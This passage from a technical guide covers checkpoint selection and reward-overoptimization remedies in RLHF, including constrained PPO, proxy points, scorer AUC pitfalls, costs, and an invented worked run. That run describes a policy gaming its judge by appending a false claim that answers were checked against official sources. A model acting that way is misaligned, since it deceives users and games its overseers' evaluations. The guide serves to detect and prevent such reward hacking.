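If the bound is correct, the true reward can't fall before the rule stops the run. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily during training, the rule picks the policy in the run with the best worst-case true reward. An unnecessarily large θ keeps the guarantee but stops the run too early. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without a stopping rule.

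Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small environments such as grids with up to 14 squares per side. It prevented every decline in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of their experiments, so most had no such decline to prevent.

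The rule is hard to apply to a language model. It uses a different distance from KL, and estimating that distance from sampled responses would take a lot of compute and give noisy results. The angle is also unknown, although the researchers suggest estimating it from expert judgments of the true reward. The rule makes most sense when it is acceptable to lose a good part of the possible gain in order to avoid any decline.

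### Why the choice can wait

Stopping a run and choosing a checkpoint are separate decisions. A team should stop when further training is no longer worth the compute, and it has to judge that from the scores available at the time. It can choose the checkpoint days later, after human raters have compared the top candidates, because saved checkpoints don't change.

Choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop can also call for different measures. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing among all saved checkpoints with choosing only among those a patience rule would have reached, using image and tabular classifiers trained for a fixed number of passes over the data. Accuracy on held-out data was often at least as good as loss for choosing among all the checkpoints, but it could do worse when it also decided when to stop. Accuracy can stay level for a while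 before rising again, and the patience rule can stop during that plateau because it doesn't count an equal score as an improvement. These were supervised classifiers, but a win rate on a few hundred prompts can stay level in the same way.

Stopping late and saving checkpoints often is sensible. A team can continue the run past the first suspicious decline, as far as the compute budget allows, and end it only after scores on fresh prompts clearly drop. If GPUs are scarce, the team can pause the run and save the optimizer's state along with the weights, so that training can resume if the decline turns out to be noise.

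Waiting also lets a team compare early and late responses side by side. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a response can look fluent by itself, while the trick behind it becomes visible only next to responses from other stages of training. The paper describes an automated agent that compares widely spaced checkpoints first, then narrows the search to the step where the hacking began. A team can likewise score widely spaced checkpoints first, then make most of its comparisons among the few checkpoints around the apparent peak.

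If the finalists still can't be told apart on the untouched prompts, the earlier one is the better default. It has moved less from the reference model, so it has had less opportunity to learn errors that all the scorers share.

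## Capping each reward component where it stops being useful

All the methods so far are ways to choose one point to stop a run. If the reward is a sum of several components, there may be no good point, because each component can stop being useful at a different time. Suppose a team rewards a model for politeness and for citing sources. Politeness improves the answers up to a score of 0.6, and citations improve them up to 0.7. The policy reaches 0.6 on politeness at step 200, when citations are still at 0.3. Citations reach 0.7 at step 400, but politeness has risen to 0.85 by then, so every checkpoint has too few citations, too much politeness, or both.

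If the team lowers the weight on politeness so that both scores reach their best values together in a run of 400 steps, those weights will be wrong for a run of 800. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adjusts the weights during training instead. The method first estimates each component's proxy point, the value beyond which raising that component lowers the gold reward. Training then brings each component to its proxy point and is designed to keep it there.

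### Finding the proxy points

The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The policy reads the last few turns of a conversation and writes the next one. Both components of the reward compare the policy's reply with the reply in the transcript. METEOR measures the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as questions or statements of information, and 0 otherwise.

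The gold reward averaged six automatic text metrics, three for overlap with the person's reply and three for the text's variety and length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics so that the gold reward would rise and then fall as either component increased. This makes it useful for studying overoptimization, but they did not intend it to model human preferences.

They estimated the proxy points in three steps:

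1. Train five policies on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, without a KL penalty.
2. Record METEOR, intent and the gold reward 20 times during each run.
3. Fit a surface that predicts the gold reward from both components, and find its highest point, leaving out regions with little data.

The gold reward rose and then fell in both kinds of run, so it peaked at a particular value of each component. The highest point of the surface, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, did not match these separate peaks. The researchers attribute this to the correlation between the two rewards.

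An invented example shows why correlation matters. Let a and b be the two components, and let the gold reward be

G = 2 − (a − 1)² − (b − 1)²

The gold reward, 2 − (a − 1)² − (b − 1)², is 0 when both components are 0 and reaches its maximum of 2 when both are 1. Suppose that training on a alone also raises b, but only half as fast, so that b = a/2. The gold reward during that run is 2 − (a − 1)² − (a/2 − 1)², which peaks at a = 1.2 because raising a beyond 1 also brings b closer to its best value. If training on b alone raises a in the same way, that run peaks at b = 1.2, so caps set from the separate runs would be 20% too high. If the components oppose each other, with b = −a/2 when training on a and a = −b/2 when training on b, the separate runs peak at 0.4, and using those values as caps would lose 36% of the possible gain.

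The peak of the fitted surface is a prediction, since none of the ten runs reached that point. The surface was also very flexible, because a general degree-10 polynomial in two variables has 66 coefficients and the ten runs supplied about 200 measurements. The surface kept its basic shape when the researchers fitted it to five measurements per run, but this is weak evidence that five are enough, since 50 measurements can't determine 66 coefficients. Training policies toward the predicted point and measuring how well they do is a better test of the prediction.

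### From a target to a training rule

Let v₁ and v₂ be the average rewards that the policy earns on the two components, and c₁ and c₂ the targets, set at the proxy points. One version of the problem is to stay as close as possible to the reference model while reaching both targets:

minimize KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to v₁ = c₁ and v₂ = c₂

The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the conditions in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

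L = −KL(π ‖ π₀) + w₁(v₁ − c₁) + w₂(v₂ − c₂)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are called Lagrange multipliers. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the weights to lower it. If a policy misses a target, some choice of weights can make L arbitrarily low, so only a policy that meets both targets can keep L from falling without limit.

For fixed weights, the targets only add a constant to L. The policy update is then ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty and a weighted sum of rewards. For a fixed policy, the slope of L with respect to w₁ is v₁ − c₁, and a small step downhill gives

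new w₁ = w₁ + η(c₁ − v₁)

where η is a learning rate. The weight rises while the component is below its target and falls when it is above.

In practice noise can make the weights unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues keep them within fixed limits. They also give the KL term a weight that depends on the others. With N components, the policy update uses

(N − sum of the weights) · A_KL + w₁A₁ + … + w_N A_N

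Each A is an advantage, which measures how much better a token scored on that reward than expected. While the components are below their targets, their weights are high and the update mostly optimizes them. Once they reach their targets, more of the weight goes to keeping the policy close to the reference model.

### Floors, caps and exact targets

The paper compares three ways to write the constraints, plus a simpler method without them:

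| Method | Training maximizes | Condition on each component |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Exactly the proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the components | At most the proxy point, with a limit on KL distance |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the squared distance from the proxy points, with fixed weights | None |

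Only All-PPO sets a literal cap. In μ-PPO, the proxy point is a floor, and the weights cannot be negative. Once a component passes its floor, its weight can drop to zero, and the pull toward the reference model will usually bring the component back down. But the component can keep rising if training on another component also raises it. ξ-PPO prevents this by allowing negative weights, so that training lowers a component that has gone too high.

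These four updates use invented numbers for one component with a target of 0.50, η = 5 and a starting weight of 0.30. The weights stay between 0 and 1 for the floor and between −1 and 1 for the exact target. Both columns use the same averages for easy comparison, although the two policies would differ in a real run.

| Update | Component's average | Target minus average | Weight with a floor | Weight with an exact target |
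|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | +0.08 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.60 |

The first update is 0.30 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.70. After the fourth update, the floor no longer affects the component, while the exact target penalizes it.

The table cuts the weights off at their limits. Moskovitz and colleagues instead used smooth curves, with w = tanh(u) for ξ-PPO, and trained the underlying number u. A given gap between target and average then moves the weight by an amount proportional to (1 − w²)². At a weight of 0.9, that is only about 4% of the movement at zero, so a high weight can take a long time to come down after the component has reached its target. They used little optimizer momentum because more of it made the weights stick this way. They also measured the averages from the rewards themselves because the value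 network's early predictions were too inaccurate to show whether a component had reached its target.

PPO-SAT applies its squared penalty to each response, but the proxy point is an average. This flaw matters for any reward with only two values. With a target of 0.48, a response with an intent reward of 1 has a penalty of 0.27, and a response with a reward of 0 has a penalty of 0.23. The policy that minimizes the penalty would therefore score 0 on every response instead of scoring 1 on 48% of them.

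### Results on short conversations

Each method ran for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. Moskovitz and colleagues gave ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT ten extra runs each to tune their fixed weights, matching the ten runs they had used to find the proxy points.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest gold rewards, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. The components behaved as the constraints required, with μ-PPO at or above the proxy points, All-PPO below them and ξ-PPO close to them. The intent score under μ-PPO kept rising past its proxy point, which may be why μ-PPO finished slightly behind. All-PPO did worse than the other two. Its objective pushes the components up while its constraints push them down, and its weights swung widely during training.

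The researchers tested whether the proxy points were good targets by moving both by 10%. With the lower targets, about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent, the gold reward rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. With the higher targets, about 0.25 and 0.53, the KL term had mostly no effect on training, and the policy overoptimized the components. Targets from the joint surface also worked better than targets from each component's separate peak. These tests support the fitted surface, at least near its maximum.

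Ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO also ran for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO was more stable, which is expected if its weights don't depend on the planned length of training. However, one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the normal length. That run's METEOR score fell below the target, and its gold reward dropped.

### Searching for the targets during one run

Ten preliminary runs are a lot of work for setting two targets. A variant called NM-PPO searches for good targets within a single run. It uses the Nelder-Mead method, which requires only the gold reward at each point it tries. With two components, NM-PPO keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. For each pair, it trains the policy with ξ-PPO until the policy reaches the targets, then measures the gold reward. It then replaces the pair that has the lowest gold reward with that pair's mirror image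 on the other side of the remaining two.

Suppose the pairs are (0.40, 0.15), (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.16), and the first has the lowest gold reward. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.17), and reflecting the first pair through it gives the next pair to try, (0.50, 0.19). If that pair does very well, the method tries a point farther in the same direction. If it does badly, the method tries a point closer in. The triangle formed by the three pairs gradually moves toward higher gold reward and shrinks around a peak.

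NM-PPO did well with 256,000 steps in total, while the other methods used about 1.4 million, including their ten preliminary runs. In another test with three components, it beat tuned PPO while using a third as many steps in total.

For the search to work, the first triangle had to be near the starting policy's scores, because random pairs were often combinations that no policy could reach, and each pair could use at most an eighth of the run. The search sometimes ended at a local peak. In one run, the policy passed through a region of high gold reward on its way to the next pair, but the search missed it because it measured gold reward only on arrival. The best pair was not always the last, so a run like this still needs saved checkpoints. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the range of achievable targets was small, which gave the first triangle a fair chance of already containing a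 good pair.

These results all come from one dataset and a model that is very small by 2026 standards, with at most three reward components and no human ratings. The sample replies also show that the gold reward is a weak measure of quality. In one example, a patient has just described a sore throat and headache, and the doctor is about to examine them. A reply from ξ-PPO that asks about a fever has a gold score of 0.70, but one from All-PPO that begins "What is the most important step of your quest?" still scores 0.63.

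Setting the targets also requires gold rewards from enough different policies to find the peak. If those rewards come from people, the same measurements could also have been used to choose a checkpoint. Capping is therefore worth the trouble mainly when no single checkpoint has every component near its best value, or when several runs can use the same targets. Reusing targets across runs is untested, and the proxy points probably move whenever the reward models change.

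### A test with one learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO on a larger policy model, Alpaca-7B, as a baseline for their own method. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold reward and relabel 30,000 comparisons. They then trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those comparisons.

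They made three changes. They used a single learned reward model instead of two text metrics. To find its proxy point, they ran PPO without a KL penalty several times, noted where the gold reward began to fall, and used the most conservative of these values. They also replaced the tanh curve with a cutoff at −1 and 1, because their large batches left few updates per run, and with tanh the weight stayed high for too long after the reward reached its target.

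ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near the target, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was unstable, and response lengths varied more erratically than with any other method in the comparison. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to define the point where overoptimization starts.

A target for the average reward does little to constrain individual responses. A policy can average 1.0 by scoring 1.0 every time, or by using an exploit to score 10 on a tenth of its responses and scoring 0 on the rest. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the proxy model's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of response. They paired policy responses with the starting model's and checked whether the proxy and gold models ranked each pair the same way. The rankings matched on 75.9% of pairs when every token was plausible given the reward model's training data, and on 58.1%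 of pairs that contained implausible tokens. Their method penalizes such tokens directly, and it reached the highest gold reward at all three proxy sizes.

The test also used only one reward, a setting where ξ-PPO adds little. With one reward and a weight w, the ideal policy is the same as for an ordinary KL penalty of strength β = (1 − w)/w. In the toy example from the first section, a proxy reward target of 0.53 would select the row with β = 0.10, which has the highest true quality in the table. Setting a single target is thus another way to choose the penalty strength, which often amounts to early stopping. Separate targets become useful when there are several reward components and nobody knows their relative weights.

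In theory, only one policy reaches the target at the smallest KL distance. A gold reward that keeps moving while the proxy reward stays level suggests that training had not settled on that policy. This is evidence against using the method instead of scoring checkpoints, but it doesn't test whether separate caps help with several learned reward models. Dai and colleagues were also comparing ξ-PPO with their own proposal, so they had less reason to tune ξ-PPO thoroughly.

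### Whether the final policy settles

Adjusting a policy and the reward weights at the same time is known to be unstable. Under ideal conditions, the theory behind the method guarantees that the averages of the policies and the weights over the whole run approach the solution. It doesn't guarantee this for the last policy, which a team would normally deploy.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with a simple game in which one player picks x to make xy as large as possible and the other picks y to make it as small as possible. The solution is x = y = 0. If each player takes a small step based on the other's current choice, then

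new x = x + αy, and new y = y − αx

With α = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the players move to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, −1). Their distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.12 to 1.25, and they keep spiraling outward. A reward component and its weight can oscillate in a similar way. The weight stays high until the component has overshot its target, then falls too far.

Li and colleagues propose an optimistic update. The policy and the weights each take a trial step, then take the real step from their original positions, each using the other's trial value. In the same game, the first three real steps lead to (0.75, −0.5), (0.25, −0.75) and (−0.25, −0.63). The distance from the solution shrinks from 1 to 0.90, 0.79 and 0.67.

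They prove that with suitable step sizes the last policy converges to the solution, provided that rewards are bounded, the reference model gives every response some probability, and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin. This proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. For neural network policies, they prove only that the last policy gets close to the solution, with a remaining gap that depends on estimation errors and the network's limits. The result covers floors and caps but not the exact targets of ξ-PPO, because an exact target is a floor and a cap at the same value, which leaves no margin.

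A constrained run therefore still needs a choice of checkpoint. Logging every component's average and weight separately for each run helps, since Moskovitz and colleagues note that averaging over seeds can hide the swings. The best candidates are checkpoints where all the components are near their targets and the weights have been steady for a while. These still need scoring by one of the methods in the earlier sections.

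### Rubrics with criteria that every response meets

Many recent reward systems have far more than two components. In rubric-based training, a judge checks each response against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward combines the results. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) cites a finding by Tyagi and colleagues (2026) that current policies had already saturated a substantial part of such rubrics or gained nothing from it.

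With GRPO, a criterion that every response in a group meets has no effect on which response the update favors, because it adds the same amount to every score. A yes-or-no criterion therefore stops pushing the policy upward only when every response meets it. If answers are best when 40% of them include a worked example, a rubric that gives a point for an example will still push the policy toward 100%. An exact target could hold the share at 40%, using the share of responses that meet the criterion as the average in the formulas above. Most rubric criteria apply to only a few prompts, so a team would probably have to set targets for groups of similar criteria. Moskovitz and colleagues did not test this extension of the method.

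### Why an accurate scorer can seem useless

Before capping or removing a component, a team may want to test whether its scorer still helps to identify good responses. The team can sample fresh responses from the current policy, label each as a success or a failure, and measure how well the component's score separates the two groups. However, Cieślak and Łubiński show that an excellent scorer can do badly on this test because the policy has improved.

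The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers trained a model on grade-school math problems, where a success needed both the right answer and the required format. They used a separate scorer for the format.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the required format | 42% | 98% |
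| Successful responses | 30% | 65% |
| Failures that are in the required format, q | 16% | 96% |
| Format scorer's AUC, successes against all failures | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Format scorer's AUC, successes against format failures only | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The last row shows that the scorer still detected wrong formats almost perfectly. Its AUC against all failures fell because the failures had changed. At first most of them had the wrong format, which the scorer could detect. By the end nearly all had the right format and a wrong answer, which a format scorer isn't meant to detect.

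The overall AUC is a weighted average:

AUC = (1 − q) · AUC against format failures + q · AUC against the other failures

The weighted average before training is 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507 = 0.919. After training, it is 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489 = 0.509, which differs slightly from the measured value because the researchers averaged over prompts. A perfect format scorer would have an AUC of 1 − q/2, which would have fallen from 0.922 to 0.519 on the same responses.

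A low AUC does not prove that the scorer is fine either. After training, the scorer's performance on format failures contributes only 4% of the overall AUC, so a value of 0.506 is consistent with any level of performance on them. In another experiment, the overall AUC was similar even though an optimizer had exploited the scorer, which rated engine designs as 99.99% likely to be feasible when only 1.8% were.

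Retraining the scorer in response to a low AUC can make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on generated programs for processing heart signals, using a scorer that checked whether each program was valid and within its time and memory limits. The scorer's AUC on this task was 1.000. Retraining it on fresh responses, labeled by overall success, lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on the type of scorer and the model that wrote the programs. When the researchers used the retrained scorers to filter candidates, more programs broke the limits and fewer succeeded. Using correct labels for the limits themselves did not always prevent the drop, because the fresh responses contained few examples of failure. In one of four settings, the AUC still fell to 0.77. Adding responses from the original policy kept it at 1.000 in all four. These scorers were small, so the effect may differ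 in size for a reward model built on a language model.

A team that caps rewards needs to distinguish a component's overall AUC from its proxy point. The AUC measures how well the component separates current successes from current failures. The proxy point depends on how the gold reward changes as the component's average rises from one checkpoint to the next. A format reward with an AUC near 0.5 may therefore be well short of its proxy point or already at it.

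Removing such a component is also risky, because nothing then stops the policy from losing the format again. A floor, as in μ-PPO, is safer because the component's weight can drop to zero while the policy uses the format and rise again if the policy stops. This works only if the scorer can still recognize bad formatting, so the team has to test it on format failures. These are hard to find late in a run: if they make up 4% of failures, a random sample of 100 will contain about four. Saving failures from early checkpoints solves most of the problem, although a scorer's accuracy on old failures may not carry over to new ones. In one test by Cieślak and Łubiński, a scorer's AUC on the kind of failure it was meant to detect was 0.965 on familiar responses and 0.821 on unfamiliar ones. The saved set should therefore also include any recent failures the team can find.

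## What each signal costs, with a worked selection

At late-2026 prices, scoring 1,000 responses with a second reward model costs about $0.02 in GPU time. Human comparisons of the same responses with an opponent model's responses cost about $2,000. It therefore makes sense to run the cheap signals on every checkpoint and the expensive ones only on the few that pass.

### A simple cost model

Each signal has a one-time set-up cost and a cost for every checkpoint it scores. The example throughout is a run with 20 checkpoints, an 8-billion-parameter policy and 1,000 held-out prompts. Prompts average 200 tokens, and the policy writes one 500-token response to each.

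All the signals can use the same responses, so the team pays to generate them only once. Ten minutes per checkpoint on one Nvidia H100 GPU is a generous allowance for loading the weights and generating the responses. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October, and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At $2.74, the responses cost $0.46 per checkpoint.

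Scoring is cheaper still. As a rule of thumb, a model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token it reads:

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

Scoring 700,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and if it averages 40% of that, the job takes 28 seconds and costs $0.02. Measuring KL distance takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference model, which costs $0.04 unless the training code has already logged the KL. Scoring with five reward models costs $0.11.

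Training the reward models costs far more than running them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on their data in about ten hours using eight A100s. Those 80 GPU-hours would cost $219 at the H100 price, which is probably too high because the A100 is an older Nvidia GPU. Training an ensemble of five would then cost about $1,100 if the team already has the preference data.

### What a judge costs

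For an LLM judge that sees each pair in both orders,

cost per checkpoint = 2 × prompts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose the judge reads 1,500 tokens per comparison (the instructions, the prompt and two responses) and writes 500. That adds up to 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens per checkpoint. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and a price list by OpenAI:

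| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $80 |

Choosing a judge from another family need not cost more, because two pairs of models from different developers have identical prices. Longer reasoning raises the cost considerably. If Sonnet 5.5 writes 2,000 tokens per verdict instead of 500, its cost rises from $16 to $46. Long instructions add less, because Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed and stored. A 3,000-token rubric would add $12 per checkpoint to Sonnet's bill at the full price, but about $0.60 at the stored price, plus a small storage charge.

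Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, which don't return results immediately, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same discount for that model. The discount is worth taking when choosing among saved checkpoints, but not when a training run is paused until the results arrive, because batch processing saves $8 per checkpoint with Sonnet, while 32 idle H100s cost $88 an hour.

A team could also train its own judge. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their reasoning judges for two or three passes, then ran 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning at 640 GPU-hours per 100 steps. The two stages take 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours in total, or $2,200 to $4,200 at the H100 price, excluding the labels. For $2,200, a team could buy Sonnet's batch verdicts on about 270 checkpoints.

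### What people and capped rewards cost

For human raters,

cost = comparisons × raters per comparison × minutes / 60 × hourly pay

Raters' time and pay vary widely, so these figures are assumptions. A rater needs about three minutes to read two 500-token responses, or about 750 words in total, and another minute to read the prompt and decide. At $30 an hour, including management and platform fees, each judgment costs $2. A thousand prompts then cost $2,000 with one rater each and $6,000 with three. Questions that need a doctor or a programmer could easily cost several times as much.

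With a fixed budget, rating more prompts is usually better than adding raters per prompt. If raters are as accurate as those in the summarization project, spending $6,000 on single ratings of 3,000 prompts gives a lead 35% larger, in standard errors, than spending it on majority votes on 1,000 prompts. Extra raters are still useful on perhaps a tenth of the prompts, to measure how often raters agree.

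Capping reward components costs most when the team has to find the proxy points with preliminary runs. Liu and colleagues trained each policy for about 120 hours on 32 A100s, which would cost $10,500 at the H100 price. Hosting a reasoning judge to supply the reward took another 32 GPUs, which would double the cost. Without the judge, ten preliminary runs would cost $105,000. Scoring each run 20 times on 1,000 prompts would add about $1,700 in total with Sonnet as the gold standard, or $400,000 with human raters.

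Searching for the targets within a single run avoids the preliminary runs, but training has to wait for a gold score at every step of the search. If people take two days to produce each score, each wait will cost $4,200 for 32 rented GPUs unless the team can release them.

### The signals side by side

The table uses Sonnet 5.5 at the batch price and one human rater per prompt. Generating the shared responses adds $0.46 per checkpoint.

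| Signal | Set-up cost | Cost per checkpoint | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL distance | None | $0.04, or nothing if logged | A minute | Policies at the same distance can differ in quality |
| Second reward model | None for an open model, about $220 to train one | $0.02 | Under a minute | Errors it shares with the training reward |
| Disagreement among five reward models | $1,100 | $0.11 | A few minutes | Errors that all five share |
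| LLM judge | None, or $400 to check it on 200 human-labeled pairs | $8 | Hours | Text that persuades the judge without being better |
| Human raters | $900 to train ten raters for three hours each | $2,000 | Days | Flattery and convincing mistakes |
| Capped reward components | $105,000 for ten full-size runs, plus gold scores | The cost of whichever signals score the checkpoints | Five days or more | Exploits that keep the average reward on target |

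Human ratings for all 20 checkpoints would cost $40,000, nearly four times as much as the $10,500 training run. KL distance, a second reward model and the judge together would cost about $170, including the responses. That is small compared with the cost of training for too long. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated cluster, 34.5% of GPU time went into training past a run's peak when no rule stopped the runs. The same share of this run would be about $3,600. A real project could waste much less, but saving even 2% of the run's cost would cover the three cheaper signals.

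These prices will soon be out of date. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs 20% less per token than the previous version. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that rent for the B300, a newer Nvidia GPU, rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 within a month. Human ratings would still be by far the most expensive way to score a checkpoint even if GPU and token prices doubled.

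### An invented run

The following run and its results are invented. A team trains an 8-billion-parameter policy against a reward model fitted to the team's own human comparisons. It saves a checkpoint each time the KL distance grows by 56%, for ten in all. The second reward model is an open one from a different model family, trained on different preference data. The ensemble has five members trained on the team's comparisons.

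Claude Sonnet 5.5 compares each checkpoint with the previous release on 1,000 held-out prompts, 200 of which have known answers. Both reward scores are in standard deviations above the reference model.

| Checkpoint | KL distance | Proxy reward | Second reward model | Disagreement | Judge win rate | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 42% | 400 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 44% | 405 |
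| 2 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 46% | 410 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 48% | 415 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 51% | 425 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 54% | 440 |
| 6 | 19 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 56% | 465 |
| 7 | 29 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 58% | 510 |
| 8 | 45 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 61% | 590 |
| 9 | 71 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 64% | 690 |
| 10 | 111 | 2.48 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 66% | 800 |

The second reward model's score peaks at checkpoint 6, while the judge's win rate is still rising at checkpoint 10. Disagreement among the five ensemble members hardly changes, but they all learned from the same comparisons as the training reward model, so they could share its errors.

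### Dropping the clearly worse checkpoints

Checkpoints 1 to 4 are easy to rule out because the second reward model and the judge both score them below checkpoint 6. Even checkpoint 4 trails by 0.20 on the second reward model and by 5 points with the judge, and both gaps are about three standard errors or more.

The late checkpoints are harder to evaluate. The second reward model scores checkpoint 10 just above checkpoint 1, but the judge ranks checkpoint 10 first. The second reward model may underrate long, thorough answers, or the judge may overrate them, and averaging these scores further won't settle which.

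An engineer therefore picks the 60 prompts on which the two scorers disagree most about checkpoints 6 and 10 and reads both responses to each, which takes about three hours. Many of checkpoint 10's answers end with a paragraph stating that the information has been checked against official sources. This is false, because the policy cannot look anything up.

Once the engineer knows the wording, a text search can count the paragraph in every response. It appears in none of checkpoint 6's responses, 0.4% of checkpoint 7's, 4% of checkpoint 8's, 27% of checkpoint 9's and 61% of checkpoint 10's. The engineer then deletes the paragraph wherever it occurs and has the judge compare the last three checkpoints again:

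| Checkpoint | Judge win rate | With the paragraph deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61% | 60% |
| 9 | 64% | 59% |
| 10 | 66% | 55% |

Most of the judge's late preference came from that paragraph. A program also checks the 200 prompts with known answers, and accuracy is 78% for checkpoint 6, 77% for checkpoint 8 and 66% for checkpoint 10. The drop rules out checkpoint 10. Checkpoint 9 is also ruled out because users would see the false claim in more than a quarter of its answers.

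### Sending the finalists to people

The conflict is now smaller, but the second reward model still ranks checkpoint 6 higher, and the judge still ranks checkpoint 8 higher even with the paragraph deleted. Human raters will compare these two checkpoints.

Checkpoints 5 and 7 are also plausible, but they are too close to checkpoint 6 for a test of this size to tell them apart. If Gao et al.'s law holds and the peak is at checkpoint 6, checkpoint 5 has about 98% of the peak gain. Raters would need many thousands of comparisons to detect that difference.

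The team generates responses to 800 fresh prompts and pays for three sets of comparisons, with one rater per prompt. At four minutes each, the 2,400 comparisons take 160 hours, or four days for ten raters working four hours a day.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint 6 against the previous release | 57% |
| Checkpoint 8 against the previous release | 53% |
| Checkpoint 6 against checkpoint 8 | 55% |

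Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Checkpoint 6 is ahead of checkpoint 8 by 2.8 standard errors in the direct comparison, and it also does better against the previous release. Several raters comment that checkpoint 8 takes too long to get to the answer, which is consistent with its responses being 27% longer. The team keeps checkpoint 6.

The bill comes to about $7,200, assuming that the engineer's time costs $100 an hour:

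| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Generating all responses | $7 |
| KL distance and all reward-model scoring | $2 |
| Training the ensemble | $1,096 |
| Judge, including the repeat with the paragraph deleted | $112 |
| Reading samples | $300 |
| Training the raters | $900 |
| Human comparisons | $4,800 |

The ensemble is the obvious signal to cut next time, because it cost almost ten times as much as the judge and the team would have chosen the same checkpoint without it.

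Scoring with the second reward model led to the same checkpoint and cost less than $0.25. But the team had no good way to know this choice was right before the human test. If the raters had preferred the longer answers, the team would have chosen checkpoint 8 from the same table.

### With a tenth of the human budget, or none

A tenth of the $5,700 spent on raters, $570, buys 285 comparisons from experienced raters who need no training. All of them should compare checkpoint 6 with checkpoint 8. If checkpoint 6's true win rate is 55%, it will come out ahead about 95% of the time, which is good enough for a tie-break, although the lead will be statistically significant only about 39% of the time. The second reward model's score and the smaller KL distance both favor checkpoint 6, so the team would keep it if the result were close to even and switch to checkpoint 8 only if the raters clearly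 preferred it.

However, the smaller test leaves out the previous release. To show that the new model is an improvement, the team would have to rely on the 56% figure from a judge that has just accepted a false claim.

Without paid raters, the team can still correct the judge for length. Suppose the previous release averages 430 tokens, length differences have a standard deviation of 250 tokens, and a test on padded copies gives a γ of 0.25 in the length formula from the section on judges. The judge's corrected win rates are then roughly 55% for checkpoint 6 and 56% for checkpoint 8, so most of checkpoint 8's lead disappears. The padding test costs about $8. Having GPT-6 Sol judge both finalists too would cost another $32 at standard prices and show whether a judge from another developer agrees.

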